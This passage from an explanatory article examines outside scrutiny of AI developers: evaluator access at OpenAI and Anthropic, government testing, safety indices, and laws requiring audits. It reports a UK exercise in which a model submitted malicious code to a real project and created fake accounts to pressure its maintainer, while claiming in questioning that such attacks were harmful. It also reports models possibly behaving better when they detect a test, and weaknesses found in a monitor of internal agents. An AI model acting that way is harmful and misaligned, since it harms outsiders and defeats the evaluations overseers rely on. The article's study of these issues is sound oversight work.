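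The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with both a leak and ordinary caution about privacy. A company can have a genuine rule about secrets and still enforce it more strictly against its critics. Outside evaluators have reason to worry either way, because employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably say less.

OpenAI kept working with METR and later disclosed a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside the company assessing its safety systems. They found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected production, but METR has not verified this. METR also said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

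Anthropic announced a more formal arrangement that autumn, which gives METR's staff "employee-like access" to offices, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic also asks its employees to share information with METR's staff. It excludes some subjects, including model architectures, because a leak could be damaging. Clear written exclusions would also protect employees, who would know in advance what they may discuss.

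### Government testing

Government evaluators can bring knowledge that a nonprofit lacks, especially about weapons and cyberattacks. In the United States, they still mostly need the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release, but they don't need it to test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 once the weights are released. The American center, CAISSI, has signed testing agreements with developers, but the public learns little from its evaluations if it no longer publishes its research.

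The UK's AI Security Institute has published more about a recent test, partly because the test went wrong. In July, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cyber exercise with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no evidence of harm.

The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why this had happened, and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not make it attack less often. When the institute asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful, so a questionnaire about the model's values would have given a misleadingly good result.

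Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their outputs also included more statements that they were being tested. They may have become safer or may have behaved better because they detected the test. Capability tests rarely have this problem, since a model gains nothing by solving a mathematics problem only when it detects a test. A public tester would have had trouble running the experiment because it required a model without its safeguards.

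### Two meanings of a safety index

Some organizations sum up safety in a single grade or score, as others do for capability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on their safety practices. The latest grades are from summer 2026. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, from December 2026, instead measures how models refuse requests.

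An expert panel can consider things that never appear in a model's answers, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models or protects employees who raise concerns. But the panel depends on what the company discloses, and its grades involve judgment. If the panel had graded Anthropic in August using only public documents, it would have read that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, but it would not have seen Anthropic's own doubts.

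Artificial Analysis can measure refusals through an ordinary endpoint, and others can repeat the test if they have the prompts. But refusals are a narrow part of safety. A model that refuses every dangerous request from a user could still behave recklessly as an agent with a legitimate task, as Mythos 5 did in the British exercise. A high refusal rate is not always good, since filters can block academic questions, as Fable 5's did on Humanity's Last Exam.

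A company could therefore do well on one index and badly on the other without either index being wrong. Averaging the two scores would be a mistake, because a customer choosing a chatbot for a school needs to know about refusals, and a legislator deciding whether to trust a developer needs to know about its practices.

### What the law requires

Most AI safety laws require developers to publish or document their own work. Far fewer require them to let someone else test it.

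| Law or code | What developers must do themselves | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models that pose systemic risk and document the results | The European Commission can evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | No compulsory testing, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
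| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No compulsory annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a safety framework | Independent auditors examine large developers every year from 2028 |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers can run these evaluations themselves. Article 92 lets the Commission run its own evaluation to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. This is much more access than an evaluator can get as a customer, but the Commission has to decide to use its power.

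Developers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as well as testing them internally. They can skip the independent testing if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search early enough and can't find a qualified evaluator.

California's law relies on disclosure. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must state in its report on a new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The law also covers models that the public can't use, but it only requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

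Publishing is still useful because a developer that has committed itself in writing is easier to hold to account, and a false statement can have legal consequences. But publication alone would not have exposed the difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, because someone had to read both.

### Should outside audits be compulsory?

Under voluntary arrangements, the developer decides which outsiders get access, what they see and what they can publish. Anthropic could drop the check on its computing power, and it could have vetoed the October review. It probably deserves credit for allowing as much scrutiny as it did, but a developer with more to hide can choose not to invite anyone. Compulsory audits would cover that developer too, and would let auditors criticize a company without risking their access to it.

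Security is the most serious objection to giving auditors more access. An auditor who learns how a leading model works could leak the design or become a target for spies, and each additional audit firm increases the number of people who pose that risk. Anthropic withholds model architectures even from METR, which otherwise has broad access, and OpenAI was prepared to dismiss three researchers over suspected disclosures. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and computers, and they can answer many questions without knowing the design. METR estimated the speed of Anthropic's progress mostly from scores, records and interviews. A law could require companies to give auditors access to this kind of evidence, while leaving a government body to examine the most sensitive details.

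Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. The evaluation took two and a half people 11 weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's time. Anthropic's staff also spent substantial time collecting data and meeting the evaluators, and an audit that covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and internal agents would cost several times as much. That would still be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models, but not for a start-up, which is a reason to limit the duty to large developers, as Illinois does.

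Expertise is harder to obtain. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments, is a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. This reliance on one small nonprofit suggests that there are few alternatives. Developers also recruit from the same group of specialists, as the job offer to METR's team member shows. If a law created demand for audits faster than people could learn to do them, companies might hire firms that make only superficial checks, and the public would learn little from the resulting certificates.

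Who pays the auditor also matters. METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses, but a commercial audit firm would, and a developer that could choose its auditor might prefer a lenient one. A regulator could assign auditors and collect the fees itself, which would weaken auditors' incentive to be lenient. Illinois's audits start in 2028, which gives new auditors time to train, but the models will change in the meantime. The start of 2028 is about 14 months after METR's assessment. If Anthropic keeps up the pace METR measured, it will make more progress in those months than two years would have brought at the earlier pace.
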